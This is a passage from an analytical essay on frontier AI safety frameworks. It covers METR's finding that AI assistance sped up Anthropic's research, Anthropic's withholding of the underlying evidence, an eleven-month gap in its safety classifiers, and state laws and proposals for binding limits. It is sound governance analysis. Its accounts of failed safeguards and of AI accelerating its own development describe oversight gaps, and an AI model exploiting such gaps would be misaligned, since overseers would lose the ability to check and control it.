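The company had trouble telling how close it was to the threshold. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out having crossed it required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In its first Risk Report, it concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026), the evaluation group, replied in May that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence.

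Anthropic wrote in its second report, in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic then let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks.

METR reported on 5 November that, on Anthropic's own measure, its models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. More computing power did not explain the change. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also reviewed the August report and said it had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the team, said Anthropic seemed to her to have already crossed the line.

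Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is the worry about information in the Oxford model. McCandlish also said the evidence was commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

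Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors ahead of its share sale that it had met the threshold, basing this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the day before, the company's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's estimate, made only days earlier, left no room for confidence that Mythos 5.2 fell short.

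Anthropic's 2023 policy could have required it to stop if it crossed a threshold. Under the new policy, it plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely, but it doesn't have to stop. The published threshold still brought out information, because it gave METR a specific claim to examine and Anthropic a defined point that it admitted reaching.

The August report also shows how a safeguard can fail after a company adopts it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. It deserves credit for reporting the mistake, but it had a written framework and still missed the gap for almost a year.

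### From promises to duties

The Center on Long-Term Risk found that governments usually write rules into law after private actors have tried them. Three American states have now done this with safety frameworks.

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

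New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report an incident within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article from The Paypers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Audits address the main weakness of the frameworks, which is that companies assess themselves.

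The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken its commitments might hurt it more than a fine.

The laws also leave the content of the promises mostly to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Some companies have also written a separate document for regulators. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to match California's law and the European Union's rules, and kept its older framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complains that Anthropic was the first to do this, and that Anthropic's version contains nothing binding about how it uses models inside the company. If he is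 right, the law enforces the weaker document, and the acceleration that METR measured happens in internal use, which that document does not regulate.

### Calls for binding limits

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models." OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

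Anthropic will not slow down on its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his review of the company's filing, Mowshowitz reports that it will accept outside evaluators on its premises but wants everything else to apply to the whole industry. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. By November it had committed to about $900 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The Oxford model would predict this behavior from a team that feared the race and could not leave it. Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements as a solution, because a team can take more precautions without falling behind if its rivals must take them too.

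In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks and submit to outside testing. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape the rules meant to control them, usually to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can pay for evaluators and audits more easily than a new one can, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden much of the states' legislation. For that reason, Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*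 that the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill.

Amodei answered such criticism by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53, the delayed release of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these costs were substantial. A power to block training would also first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, so the company would be unlikely to seek it purely for advantage. Much of the dispute depends on the details of the rules. A rule that applies only above a high level of revenue or computing power does little harm to small competitors. A federal law that overrides stricter state laws, however, could leave the largest companies with fewer duties than they have now.

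The frameworks give mixed evidence on the anticipation doubt. Companies named dangers such as AI-accelerated research before their models posed them, but OpenAI's first framework was obsolete within three years and Anthropic could not define its later levels on time. The evidence on the application doubt is also mixed. Classifiers and security controls work in commercial products, but tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's abandoned pledge and the missed Seoul deadlines support the adoption doubt, while OpenAI's decision to shelve a model counts against it. The unnoticed gap in Anthropic's classifiers supports the performance doubt, which remains untested for the catastrophes that the frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.
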